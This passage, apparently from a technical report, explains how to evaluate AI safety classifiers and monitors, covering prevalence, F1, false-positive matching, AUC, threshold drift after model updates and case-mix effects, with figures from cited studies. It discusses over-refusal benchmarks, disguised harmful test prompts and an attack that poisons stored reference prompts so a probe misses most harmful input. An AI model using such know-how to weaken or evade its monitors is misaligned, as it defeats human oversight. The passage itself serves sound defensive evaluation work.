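| | Catch rate | False-positive rate | F1 at 50% prevalence | F1 at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 95% | 5% | 0.95 | 0.28 |
| Lenient | 80% | 0.5% | 0.89 | 0.70 |

The strict classifier has the higher F1 when more than about 19% of cases are harmful, and the lenient classifier has the higher F1 when the share is lower. Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020), in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, show that changing the prevalence can also switch the ranking by area under the precision–recall curve, even though this metric covers every threshold. They warn that researchers could exploit this by picking the prevalence at which their own classifier scores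 highest.

For this reason the developer of a classifier should not pick the reference after seeing the results. Whoever will run the classifier and deal with its alarms should choose it, because they know, or can find out, what their traffic looks like. Siblini and colleagues suggest that a supplier and a client agree on a value in advance. To anticipate deployment, they suggest using the lowest plausible prevalence, which gives the worst case for precision. A public benchmark is not tied to a single deployment, so Brabec and colleagues' advice to plot the metric over a range of prevalences is more useful there.

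A reference prevalence of 50% assumes that half of all requests are harmful, so it is less neutral than it seems. At that prevalence, about one in every 90 alarms from the classifier at the start of this section would be false. At a prevalence of 0.1%, reviewers would see eleven false alarms for each real one, and a system that blocks automatically would block eleven legitimate requests for each harmful one. The choice of reference also affects rankings. Siblini and colleagues found that on test sets where under 1% of cases were positive, metrics calibrated to 50% gave false positives so little weight that they ranked models more like AUC did than like the original metrics did.

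Realistic values for prevalence are hard to find. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests monitors that predict unethical behaviour by language models, reports precision at a prevalence of 8%. The figure comes from studies of malicious queries by real users, and *PreAct-Bench* describes it as only a proxy for how often models misbehave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) more directly samples traffic from a two-week window after the release of GPT-5.4 Thinking and counts the share of items in each category. An operator could do the same if the sample included traffic the classifier let through. At a prevalence of 0.1%, though, a random sample of 10,000 items would contain only about ten harmful ones, so the estimate would be rough.

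### Expected cost

Another option is to skip precision and add up the harm from both kinds of error. If a miss costs $C_m$ and a false alarm costs $C_f$, the expected cost per case is

$$\pi (1-c)\, C_m + (1-\pi) f\, C_f.$$

Baygin and colleagues calculated this for one set of scores at several thresholds, with a prevalence of 10% and a miss costing 20 times as much as a false alarm. The last column below uses the same formula with a prevalence of 1%. Costs are per 1,000 cases, with one false alarm counted as 1.

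| How the threshold was chosen | Catch rate | False-positive rate | F1 at 10% | Cost at 10% | Cost at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default of 0.5 | 82% | 6.0% | 0.70 | 414 | 95 |
| Highest F1 | 78% | 3.7% | 0.74 | 474 | 81 |
| Catch rate of at least 95% | 95% | 19.3% | 0.52 | 274 | 201 |

At 10% prevalence, the threshold with the best F1 has the highest cost of the three. F1 weights misses and false alarms equally in its denominator, while the cost formula here weights a miss 20 times as heavily as a false alarm. At 1% prevalence, the order of costs reverses because there are so many harmless cases that the false alarms from a 19% false-positive rate outweigh the extra harmful cases caught. Comparing costs therefore requires a reference prevalence, just as calibrated precision does.

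One weakness of the cost formula is that nobody knows how bad a miss will be. It may be an insult that reaches a user or usable instructions for a weapon, and a single number for both would be hard to defend. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, argues in *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* that a social platform can tolerate a few misses, while a child-safety tool should accept more false positives. Choosing a classifier always involves some view of this trade-off, and the formula at least makes people write it down. The formula can also be used to calculate how bad a miss would have to be for one classifier to beat another.

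### Small test sets and rare harm

Calibration corrects for prevalence, but it also magnifies any error in the false-positive rate. Suppose a tester finds one false positive in 1,000 harmless cases and the catch rate is exactly 90%. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the formula gives a precision of 47%. But the exact (Clopper-Pearson) 95% interval for the false-positive rate runs from about 0.0025% to 0.56%, so the precision could be anywhere from about 14% to 97%. The Wilson interval gives a range of 14% to 84%, which is not much more useful.

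COGNIT-Guard's precision also falls when a smaller share of cases is harmful. It was 99.7% on a test set where 61% of cases were harmful. At a prevalence of 1%, its catch rate and its one false alarm in 238 harmless cases imply a precision of about 70%, but the Wilson interval for the false-positive rate corresponds to a precision anywhere from 30% to 93%.

Brabec and colleagues prove that, at any prevalence, the range of possible precisions is at most as wide as the larger of two relative errors. These are the catch rate's margin of error divided by the catch rate, and the false-positive rate's margin of error divided by the false-positive rate. In one of their examples, the catch rate is 60%, plus or minus 6 points, and the false-positive rate is 0.1%, plus or minus 0.01 points. Both relative errors are 10%, so the range is at most 10 points wide. Raising the margin on the false-positive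 rate to 0.05 points, which is still small in absolute terms, raises the bound to 50 points, and the actual range reaches about 31 points at the worst prevalence.

The relative error of the false-positive rate is therefore what matters, and it depends mainly on how many false positives the test produced. A 95% margin of error of about 20% of the rate requires roughly 100 false positives. A classifier that wrongly flags one harmless case in 1,000 would have to be tested on about 100,000 harmless cases to produce that many.

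Testers should therefore not discard cases to make a test set resemble real traffic. Brabec and colleagues illustrate this with an image classifier for detecting one kind of lizard, which appeared in 0.1% of the pictures. To estimate its performance at a prevalence of 1%, they removed pictures without the lizard at random until 5,000 pictures remained, and repeated this 30 times. The precision–recall curves varied considerably between repetitions, while the formula gave a single curve based on all the data. A test set needs enough harmful and harmless cases to measure both rates well, whatever their proportions in real traffic.

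### How guardrail benchmarks report F1

F1 is usually the main metric reported for safety classifiers, but the share of harmful cases differs between test sets. *CHILLGuard* (2026), a classifier for Chinese text, uses F1 as its core metric because accuracy can mislead on imbalanced data, but imbalance can affect F1 too. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) instead uses accuracy as its main outcome for ten classifiers, with both error rates as secondary measures.

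The headline figure from Artificial Analysis is an average of F1 scores on three test sets. About 7% of prompts are toxic in one of them, ToxicChat, while 44% are unsafe in another, XSTest. A classifier with a catch rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5% on both would get an F1 of about 0.70 on ToxicChat and 0.92 on XSTest. Artificial Analysis gives each test set equal weight, which stops the largest from dominating the average but doesn't remove this difference. It also publishes the catch rate and the share of safe content allowed, neither of which depends on the share of harmful prompts.

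*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) averages F1 over seven benchmarks and also reports its classifiers' lowest scores, 83.5 for the small classifier and 84.5 for the larger one. A low F1 on one benchmark could mean that its cases are difficult, or just that few of them are harmful.

Three of the four sources in the benchmark by Harsh and colleagues contain only harmful prompts, so precision is always 100% and F1 reduces to $2c/(1+c)$, where $c$ is the catch rate. A rule that flags everything would get an F1 of 1. On BeaverTails, one of these three sources, Qwen Guard caught 95% of harmful prompts and its F1 was 0.97. On RealToxicityPrompts, where 47% of prompts were harmful, it caught 80% and its F1 was 0.69. If RealToxicityPrompts had also contained only harmful prompts, a catch rate of 80% would have given an F1 of 0.89, so most of the gap between the two F1 scores comes from the harmless prompts in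 RealToxicityPrompts.

One test set in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) has no harmless requests, while in another set, of 945 responses, only 6.5% are harmful. On those responses, fifteen extra false positives and one extra miss reduced precision from 0.689 to 0.568, although fifteen is under 2% of the harmless responses. The report also uses three carefully defined F1 scores: the F1 for harmful cases, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and safe cases, and an F1 computed after pooling separate safe and harmful sets, which depends on how many cases come from each set.

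Other benchmarks make comparison easier. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) generates safe counterparts to its unsafe examples to balance the test set, and reports the catch rate and false-positive rate as well as F1. Balancing should make its F1 scores more comparable across subject areas, though precision still looks higher on a balanced set than it would on ordinary traffic. *TRACE* also reports miss rates and false-positive rates alongside F1.

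If a benchmark leaves out the false-positive rate, readers can often recover it. Given the precision $P$, the catch rate and the prevalence of the test set,

$$f = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{c\,(1-P)}{P}.$$

Harsh and colleagues rank classifiers by catch rate because they consider misses worse than false alarms. Qwen Guard comes first with 84%, ahead of NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety with 77%. The two classifiers' precision figures imply false-positive rates of about 46% for Qwen Guard and 31% for Nemotron. In the benchmark, where 54.7% of cases are harmful, Qwen Guard is the better choice as long as a miss is at least 1.8 times as bad as a false alarm. If only 1% of cases were harmful, a miss would have to be about 220 times as bad. Both ratios depend on the false-positive rates, which could be quite different on ordinary chatbot traffic, because the benchmark's harmless cases all come from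 RealToxicityPrompts and include prompts that scored just below the toxicity cut-off.

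## False alarms, thresholds and harmless traffic

A catch rate means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold. For example, a rule that flags 80% of all cases at random will catch about 80% of the harmful ones but also flag about 80% of the harmless ones.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) reports that Deepset v2, a detector of malicious prompts, caught 99.8% of attacks but also flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts. ProtectAI Guard v2 flagged only 4.2% of harmless prompts, but it caught just 8% of indirect prompt injections and none of the plainly harmful requests. A ranking by catch rate alone would put Deepset v2 far ahead, although hardly anyone could deploy a detector with so many false alarms.

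In the same paper, a language model judged 10,054 prompts under four sets of instructions. It caught 11% of the indirect injections with a false-positive rate of 1.4% under one set, and 93% with a rate of 18.9% under another. Rewording the instructions had much the same effect as moving a threshold.

### Matching the false-positive rates

The usual remedy is to give every classifier the same false-positive rate and then compare catch rates:

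1. Choose a reference set of harmless cases and a target rate, such as 1%.
2. Score the reference set with each classifier and set its threshold so that 1% of the cases reach it. With 1,000 cases, this is the tenth-highest score. If several cases tie there, move up to the next score.
3. Check the thresholds on other harmless cases, because a threshold always looks accurate on the cases that determined it.
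4. Run the classifiers on the same harmful cases and compare their catch rates, using the paired test for equal cases.

Here is an invented example:

| | Catch rate at default threshold | False-positive rate at default threshold | Catch rate at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier | 92% | 6% | 71% |
| Second classifier | 84% | 1% | 84% |

The first classifier leads by 8 points at the default thresholds but trails by 13 points once the false-alarm rates are matched. The order could change again at a target rate of 5%, because ROC curves can cross. Testers should therefore base the target on how many false alarms the operator can tolerate, and fix it before they see the results.

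Matching is more accurate with a larger reference set. If a threshold is set at the tenth-highest of 1,000 independent scores, the true false-positive rate has a 95% chance of lying between about 0.5% and 1.7%. With the fiftieth-highest of 5,000 scores, the range narrows to about 0.7% to 1.3%. Two classifiers with a nominal rate of 1% can therefore have quite different true rates.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a study of monitors for AI agents, shows why step 3 matters. It tested two monitors on 762 new requests, using thresholds certified for a 5% false-positive rate. The monitor that reads only observable behaviour had an actual false-positive rate of 3.3% and caught 62.3% of harmful cases. The monitor that also reads the model's internal activations had a rate of 2.1% and caught 70.7%. Although the false-positive rates differed, the second monitor still ranks higher because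 it caught more harmful cases with fewer false alarms. If it had caught more with more false alarms, the false-positive rates would have needed to be matched again before the monitors could be ranked.

Some classifiers return only a verdict, without a score. To compare one with a classifier that does return a score, a tester can adjust the second classifier's threshold until both have the same false-positive rate. *When Benchmarks Lie* does roughly this when it compares its own probe with Llama Guard. At a threshold of 0.9, the probe flagged 3.7% of harmless prompts, close to Llama Guard's 3.0%. The probe caught 30.6 percentage points more of the jailbreaks, but it caught 64.7% of plainly harmful requests, compared with 97.4% for Llama Guard.

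If neither classifier's threshold can be adjusted, a lower false-positive rate may just mean that the classifier is more permissive. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) interprets its own results this way. Of 1,805 harmless prompts, Llama Guard rejected 33, the guardrail JBShield rejected one, and GradSafe rejected three. Llama Guard also rejected more attacks.

Matching false-alarm rates can remove a classifier's apparent advantage. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) compares monitors that read internal states with simpler signals, such as the probability that the model's reply begins with a refusal. At the same false-alarm rate, the internal monitors did no better than the simpler signals. They caught some harmful prompts that the refusal signal missed, so using both might still help.

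### AUC and partial AUC

AUC, often written AUROC, requires no target false-positive rate because it averages over all of them. This averaging is also its main weakness. If an operator can tolerate a false-positive rate of at most 1%, only the leftmost hundredth of the ROC curve matters, and that part contributes at most 0.01 to the AUC.

Two classifiers with the same AUC can catch very different shares of harmful cases at a low false-positive rate. In an imaginary example, both have an AUC of 0.99. The first catches 98% of harmful cases with almost no false positives, and its ROC curve then rises in a straight line to the top right corner. The second catches nothing until its false-positive rate reaches 1%, and then catches everything. At a false-positive rate of 0.5%, the first catches 98% of harmful cases and the second catches none.

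A monitor can have a higher AUC on one test set than on another and still catch fewer harmful cases there at a given threshold. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, the monitor that combined behaviour and activations had an AUC of 0.957 on one test set, where it caught 64% of harmful cases at the threshold certified for 5% false positives and 74% at the one for 10%. On the other test set its AUC was 0.935, but it caught 72% and 78%. The study had required at least 80% at both thresholds, so the monitor failed on both test sets even though most readers would consider its AUCs high.

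There is still a good case for AUC. It uses every score, so it is usually less noisy than a catch rate that depends on the few highest-scoring harmless cases. It is also useful early in development, when nobody knows how many false alarms the eventual operator will accept. Choosing a classifier by AUC often gives the same result as choosing by a threshold-based metric. In *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), which tests detectors of unusual conditions in reinforcement learning, choosing by AUC and choosing by false-positive rate at a 95% catch rate gave the same result for eight of nine kinds of anomaly. This gives some support for using AUC as a first filter, but it comes from a different field, and a 95% catch rate may require more false alarms than is acceptable for a safety classifier.

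Partial AUC is a compromise. It takes the area under the ROC curve only up to a chosen false-positive rate $\alpha$. Dividing by $\alpha$ turns it into an average catch rate over that range:

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^{\alpha} c(f)\,df,$$

where $c(f)$ is the catch rate at false-positive rate $f$. For the ROC curve in the first section, with catch rates of 60% at a 2% false-positive rate and 80% at 10%, the partial AUC up to 10% is 0.062, so the average catch rate is 62%. This ignores the irrelevant right-hand side of the curve and depends less on a single threshold than a matched catch rate does. But it is harder to interpret, since no deployed system runs at an average of thresholds, and someone still has to choose $\alpha$.

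The catch rate at the intended false-positive rate should come first in a deployment decision. If testers don't know the intended rate, they can report catch rates at false-positive rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5%, and plot the ROC curve with a logarithmic horizontal axis so that the low rates are visible.

### The match holds only for the reference set

Two classifiers with the same false-positive rate on one harmless set can have different rates on another. *Constitutional Classifiers++* set a probe and two separate classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the other two did.

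A single classifier's false-positive rate can also vary widely between subjects. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) tested its detector, LADE, on harmless professional questions. With the model Qwen3-8B, LADE flagged 0.47% of legal questions, 4.50% of medical questions and 12.13% of computer security questions. The overall rate would be 5.7% if traffic were divided equally between the three subjects, but about 1.3% if 90% of questions were legal and the rest were split equally between the other two. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, LADE flagged none of the 750 security questions, so the rate for a subject also depends on the model.

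The language-model judge in *When Benchmarks Lie* caught 93% of indirect injections under one set of instructions. Under the same instructions, it flagged 40.6% of prompts from OpenOrca, a general collection of instructions, and 91.1% of harmless emails from a prompt-injection benchmark. A tester who used only one of these two datasets would badly misjudge the false-alarm rate on the other.

In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, Xiao (2026) tried to set a threshold in advance and carry it over to new cases. The classifier, DonkeyRail, compares an email agent's reply with the records it has retrieved to find copied text that might spread a malicious instruction to other agents. Xiao chose a strict threshold for each of two models, and neither produced any false alarms on 192 harmless replies. On 192 replies written from new templates, the same thresholds produced 15 false alarms for one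 model and 69 for the other. The stricter threshold also reduced the number of working malicious instructions caught from 11 of 19 to one. Half of the harmless replies involved authorised quotation or reuse of a template, which look like copying by design, so these rates do not apply to ordinary email. They do show that a threshold that produces no false alarms on one set of replies can still produce them on another.

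### Harmless prompts that look harmful

Ordinary traffic consists mostly of requests that no sensible classifier would flag, so some test sets concentrate on the difficult ones. *XSTest* (2023) is a small hand-written suite that tests for exaggerated safety behaviour, where a model refuses requests that only sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. It has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. OR-Bench (Over-Refusal Benchmark) has a similar purpose and includes 600 toxic prompts, which expose a model that achieves a low refusal rate by accepting everything.

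*A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports a false-positive rate of 4.80% on XSTest for its classifier, Arbiter. That is 12 false alarms on 250 safe prompts, with a Wilson interval of 2.8% to 8.2%. Few ordinary users write prompts like these, so the rate does not measure how often Arbiter would block ordinary users.

A harder set doesn't always give a much higher false-alarm rate. In *HE-Guardrail*, Llama Guard rejected 2.20% of 1,000 OR-Bench prompts and 1.37% of 805 prompts from AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. This difference could easily be chance. *SelfGrader* (2026) reports a clearer contrast for Prompt Guard, which flagged 2.50% of OR-Bench but averaged 0.93% over four harmless sets, including OR-Bench. If that average is unweighted, Prompt Guard averaged only about 0.4% on the other three, which cover mathematics, coding and general instructions.

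Difficult test sets can also become easier with time. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) notes that XSTest may be getting easier for the newest models.

Ordinary traffic shows how often users in general meet a false alarm, but this rate can easily hide false alarms among people whose legitimate work resembles misuse, such as nurses and security researchers. If one request in a thousand is legitimate but sensitive, a classifier could block every such request and add only 0.1 percentage points to its overall false-positive rate. A difficult set shows how often the classifier blocks these people's legitimate requests.

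Testers can apply several limits at once when choosing thresholds. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, the earlier Anthropic paper on these safeguards, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) searched for the thresholds with the highest catch rate that stayed within three limits. The full system could flag at most 5% of single-turn WildChat queries. It could also add at most 0.5 points to the unguarded model's false-positive rate on multi-turn WildChat queries, and at most 5 points on OR-Bench. The classifiers had little effect on general traffic but raised false positives more noticeably on chemistry questions, the area they were built to cover.

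### When the flag rate can replace the false-positive rate

An operator usually can't label all of its traffic, but it can count flags. Solving the first section's flag-rate formula for the false-positive rate $f$, with $r$ for the flag rate, gives

$$f = \frac{r - \pi c}{1-\pi}.$$

The flag rate is a weighted average of $c$ and $f$, so it always lies between them. For any classifier that flags harmful cases more readily than harmless ones, the false-positive rate is therefore at most equal to the flag rate. How far below it lies depends on prevalence. For a flag rate of 0.05% and a catch rate of 90%:

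| Prevalence | Flag rate due to harmful cases | Implied false-positive rate | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.0009% | 0.049% | 98% |
| 0.01% | 0.009% | 0.041% | 82% |
| 0.05% | 0.045% | 0.005% | 10% |

The flag rate $r$ is a good substitute for the false-positive rate when $\pi c$, the part of $r$ due to harmful cases, is small compared with the whole. Rare harm does not guarantee this, because flags may be just as rare. In the last row, only one query in 2,000 is harmful, but the flag rate is ten times the false-positive rate.

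Using the overall flag rate as an estimate of the false-positive rate is much safer when the flag rate is high. An early prototype described by Sharma and colleagues refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Even if 1% of that traffic had been harmful and the prototype had caught all of it, the false-positive rate would have been above 43%.

An operator can estimate the false alarm rate $f$ more accurately by reviewing a random sample of the flagged cases. If a share $P$ of those cases are harmful, then $f = r(1-P)/(1-\pi)$, which is very close to $r(1-P)$ when harm is rare. This calculation doesn't require an estimate of the catch rate.

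### Anthropic's production figures

*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic for its final system, and compares it with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported a year earlier. Taken at face value, this is a reduction by a factor of 7.6. The paper's own comparison of four systems gives a different picture:

| System | Model it guarded | Refusal rate on production traffic |
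|---|---|---|
| Older design, reimplemented | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier, which reads each answer together with its prompt | Claude Opus 4 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade, which sends only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with a probe as the first stage | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.050% |

The final system refuses about a third less often than the paper's own version of the older design, but nearly 40% more often than the two-stage cascade. Since two of the other designs have lower refusal rates, the reasons to prefer the final system are that it uses much less compute and has better red-team results.

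The 0.38% and the 0.05% also measure different things. Sharma and colleagues took 5,000 random conversations from free and paying users of Claude.ai and calculated how much the classifiers increased the refusal rate of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New). This increase excludes requests that the model would have refused anyway, so the classifiers could have flagged more than 0.38%. The 0.05% is the proportion of queries that the system refused. If one refused query makes the whole conversation count as refused, the rate per conversation will be higher than the rate per query, because a conversation can contain several queries.

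The classifiers also screened for different content. Those that produced the 0.38% figure looked only for chemical-weapons content, while the newer research also covers biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues also applied their improved method to the broader rules from their red-team exercise. The resulting system refused about 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic, and the improvement would look even larger compared with that figure.

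Chance does not plausibly explain the gap. An increase of 0.38 percentage points in 5,000 conversations is 19 conversations. If the classifiers only ever added refusals, the Wilson interval is about 0.24% to 0.59%, well above 0.073%. The 0.38 and 0.073 figures both describe systems with separate classifiers for inputs and outputs, so something other than this basic design must account for the fivefold difference, such as the thresholds, training, rules or traffic.

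The measurement periods are not entirely clear either. According to the main text of *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the 0.05% comes from a shadow deployment, in which a classifier runs on live traffic without blocking it, between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. According to the caption of the chart comparing all four systems, the refusal rates come from the first week after each system's deployment. If the caption is right, the four rates come from different weeks, and probably from different users and models. The older design and the exchange classifier were both set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, but in production one refused almost twice as much as the other. Differences in traffic may explain part of that gap.

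All four figures are flag rates, so they also don't show how many refusals were mistakes. Suppose 0.05% of queries were harmful and the cascade and the final system both had a false-positive rate of 0.006%. Raising the catch rate from 60% to 88% would then raise the flag rate from 0.036% to 0.050% with no extra false alarms. These catch rates are invented, but they are consistent with the published refusal rates. A fair test would run all four systems on the same traffic and have people review a sample of the flags from each.

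### Thresholds after a model update

A threshold chosen to match a given false-positive rate can stop producing that rate when the underlying model changes. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* set its probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts before each update. After the updates, the false-positive rate had at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fallen by more than half in one.

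The false-positive rate rose most, from 1.01% to 15.12%, when a probe built on the base version of Mistral-7B was applied to the version trained to follow instructions. The probe's catch rate doubled from 39.6% to 79.1%, so someone who looked only at catch rates would have concluded that the update had greatly improved the probe. Once the threshold was reset to give a 1% false-positive rate, the probe caught 35.1%, slightly less than before the update. AUC fell by only 0.0058, too small a drop to raise concern.

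AUC doesn't reflect this problem because it depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose harmless scores follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is set to flag 1% of them. If an update raises every harmful and harmless score by 1, the order and the AUC stay the same, but the classifier now flags about 9% of harmless cases. In the study, changes in the mean and spread of the harmless scores alone reproduced the change in false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in about 90% of the later tests.

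The one failure in the other direction is more worrying for safety. The catch rate fell from 73.8% to 36.5% between two versions of Mistral-7B-Instruct, while AUC barely changed (0.978 to 0.973).

A threshold can also keep the false alarm rate close to its original level on the reference set but not on other harmless prompts. After an update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, the probe flagged harmless prompts from the reference population 1.17 times as often as before, but it flagged the safe prompts in XSTest 2.18 times as often.

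To repair the threshold, the operator only has to run the stored harmless prompts through the updated model and reset it, which requires no new labels. In the nine comparisons where the study tried this, the average false-positive rate returned to within 2% of its target. The stored prompts must be secure, though. If an attacker replaces ten of 1,000 with harmful prompts that score very highly, the new 1% threshold ends up above every harmless prompt's score, and the probe then catches less than 2% of harmful prompts.

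The study covers open models with up to 9 billion parameters and probes built for the study, so it doesn't show how often deployed safeguards drift. Eight of the ten increases came from the first group of nine comparisons, most of which involved updates that turned a base model into an assistant. The prompts in that group also had a different format, so the kind of update may not be the cause of the increases.

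### A false-positive rate of 50% that was really 1.5%

A high reported false-positive rate sometimes comes from a calculation error rather than a poorly chosen threshold. Xiao recalculated the published results for 21 versions of DonkeyRail. One version had a reported false-positive rate of 0.500036 at a threshold of 0.5, which would make it useless. When Xiao counted its decisions directly, it had 23 false alarms in 1,500 harmless cases, or 1.5%, and a catch rate of 99.7%.

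The error came from the way the code read the ROC curve. The software lists false-positive rates only at thresholds that match scores in the data. If 0.5 was not among them, the code estimated the rate from a straight line between the two nearest thresholds. This version of the classifier scores each case on a single yes-or-no question, so it produces only two scores, one near each end of the scale. At the higher score the false-positive rate is 1.5%, and at the lower one the classifier flags everything, so the rate is 100%. Halfway between them, the line gives about 50%, a rate the classifier does not have at any threshold.

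All 21 versions had the same fault, and direct counting changed the false-positive rate in 19 of them. For the main version, the rate fell slightly, from 2.16% to 1.93%. The AUC was unaffected because calculating it doesn't involve the faulty step.

Readers can sometimes catch this kind of mistake without the data. A false-positive rate multiplied by the number of harmless cases should give a whole number, apart from rounding. Here 0.500036 × 1,500 is 750.054, which is too far from a whole number for rounding to explain.

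## Different mixes of easy and hard cases

Replacing blatant requests for harm with disguised ones usually lowers a classifier's catch rate, while adding harmless cases to the test set doesn't change it. If two classifiers faced different proportions of easy and hard cases, the better one can have the lower catch rate. Medical researchers have studied this problem for decades because it also affects diagnostic tests.

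### The spectrum effect

A medical test's sensitivity, or catch rate, depends on how severe the disease is in the patients tested. Researchers call this the spectrum effect. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) traces the idea to Ransohoff and Feinstein, who observed in 1978 that a study can misrepresent a test if it includes too narrow a range of patients.

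The effect arises because many diseases are a matter of degree and every test has some measurement error. A small error rarely changes the result for a patient far above the cut-off for a diagnosis, but it can easily change the result for one just above it. Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated two populations in which 20% of people had the disease. Sensitivity was 85% in the population with many people near the cut-off and 98% in the population with few. Safety classifiers with a threshold behave similarly, because a blatant request for a bomb recipe scores far above the threshold, while a well-disguised one may score just above or below it.

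Lunet, Peleteiro and colleagues (2009), in *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test*, found a large difference in sensitivity between two groups of real patients. Two pathologists looked for the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* in biopsies under a microscope, with a DNA test as the reference for infection. They found 100 of 104 infections in a Portuguese group (96.2%) but only 63 of 95 in a Mozambican group (66.3%). Prevalence was similar, at 98% and 93%.

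The likely reason is that the Mozambican patients had lighter infections. Among infections that both methods detected, 20.6% in Mozambique and 5.0% in Portugal had a low density of bacteria. These figures leave out the infections that the pathologists missed, which were probably lighter still. This explanation is not proven, because the Portuguese patients were shipyard workers while the Mozambicans were hospital outpatients, and the laboratories prepared the DNA samples differently.

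The spectrum effect also limits how well adjusting for prevalence works. Usher-Smith and colleagues imagine a doctor who reads two studies of a test for bacterial infection. One compared patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with patients from an orthopaedic clinic, and reported a sensitivity of 97% and a false-positive rate of 3%. The other used the general population and reported 72% and 8%. If 10% of the doctor's patients are infected, a positive result is right 78% of the time according to the first study and 50% according to the second. Both calculations use the correct prevalence, but the first study's patients were easier to tell apart than the doctor's own.

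### Guardrails on familiar and unfamiliar prompts

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, published in November 2025, Young tested ten guardrail models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new prompts written for the study. Many of the new prompts present a harmful aim as business or research. One, for example, claims to come from a security team that needs to know how to bypass multi-factor authentication. These are the results for five of the models:

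| Guardrail | Accuracy on public prompts | Accuracy on new prompts | False-positive rate on all harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 8.8% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 8.2% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 12.0% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 35.9% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 34.3% |

Qwen3Guard is the best of the five on the public prompts and the worst on the new ones. With 145 new prompts, the margin of error is about 8 points, so chance can't explain its 57-point drop. Chance could explain the order of the top three models on the new prompts, because their scores are within 4 points of each other.

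Accuracy is an awkward measure here because it combines results on harmful and harmless prompts. Judging by the study's totals, about 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with only ten of the new ones. By a rough estimate from the same totals, Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and between 29% and 36% of the harmful new ones, so its fall in accuracy reflects a real drop in detection. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B caught about half of the harmful prompts in each set.

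Young concludes that the ability to generalise should be the main criterion for choosing a guardrail, and that Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B or LlamaGuard-3-1B may be a better choice where new attacks are likely. Both models flagged about a third of harmless prompts, which is a good reason to doubt this conclusion. Even a useless rule that flagged half of all prompts at random would show no gap between public and new prompts.

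It's also unclear why the new prompts were harder. The guardrails may have been trained on the public prompts or very similar ones, though Young acknowledges that the results can't prove this. But the purpose of the new prompts is also less obvious, so they might have been difficult even for a guardrail that had never seen a public benchmark. Some of their labels are also debatable. The "boundary cases" include a question about which household chemicals should never be mixed, and the study usually counted it as a miss when a guardrail allowed a prompt in this category.

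*When Benchmarks Lie* (February 2026) separates familiarity from disguise more cleanly. It trained probes on 18 datasets of malicious and harmless prompts and tested them in two ways. In the usual test, the probe had trained on other prompts from the same datasets. In the stricter test, it had trained on every dataset except the one that supplied the test prompts. With a probe on Llama-3.1-8B, AUC was 0.996 in the usual test and 0.912 in the stricter one. Across four models, the difference ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

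The prompts in the two tests came from the same sources, so most of the difference should be due to familiarity. For the six datasets with an official test set, leaving the dataset out of training reduced accuracy by 1.2 to 25.4 points. One reason is that many of the datasets contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a probe could do well by recognising the source. A separate classifier correctly identified a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time.

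A prompt can therefore be easy for one classifier and hard for another because only one of them trained on data from the prompt's source. This complicates any comparison that sorts cases into "easy" and "hard", including those in the rest of this section.

### How case mix can reverse a ranking

Suppose testers give classifiers A and B 1,000 harmful cases each, but B's test contains many more hard cases:

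| | Easy cases caught | Hard cases caught | All cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 855 of 900 (95%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 905 of 1,000 (90.5%) |
| B | 196 of 200 (98%) | 480 of 800 (60%) | 676 of 1,000 (67.6%) |

A's overall catch rate is almost 23 points higher, although B is better on both easy and hard cases. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It occurs because A was tested mostly on easy cases and B mostly on hard ones. Testing more cases in the same proportions would not remove the reversal.

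Scoring both classifiers on the same mix removes the reversal. On A's mix, B would catch 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 60% = 94.2%, compared with A's 90.5%. On B's mix, A would catch 59%, compared with B's 67.6%. If half of the cases were hard, B would catch 79% and A would catch 72.5%.

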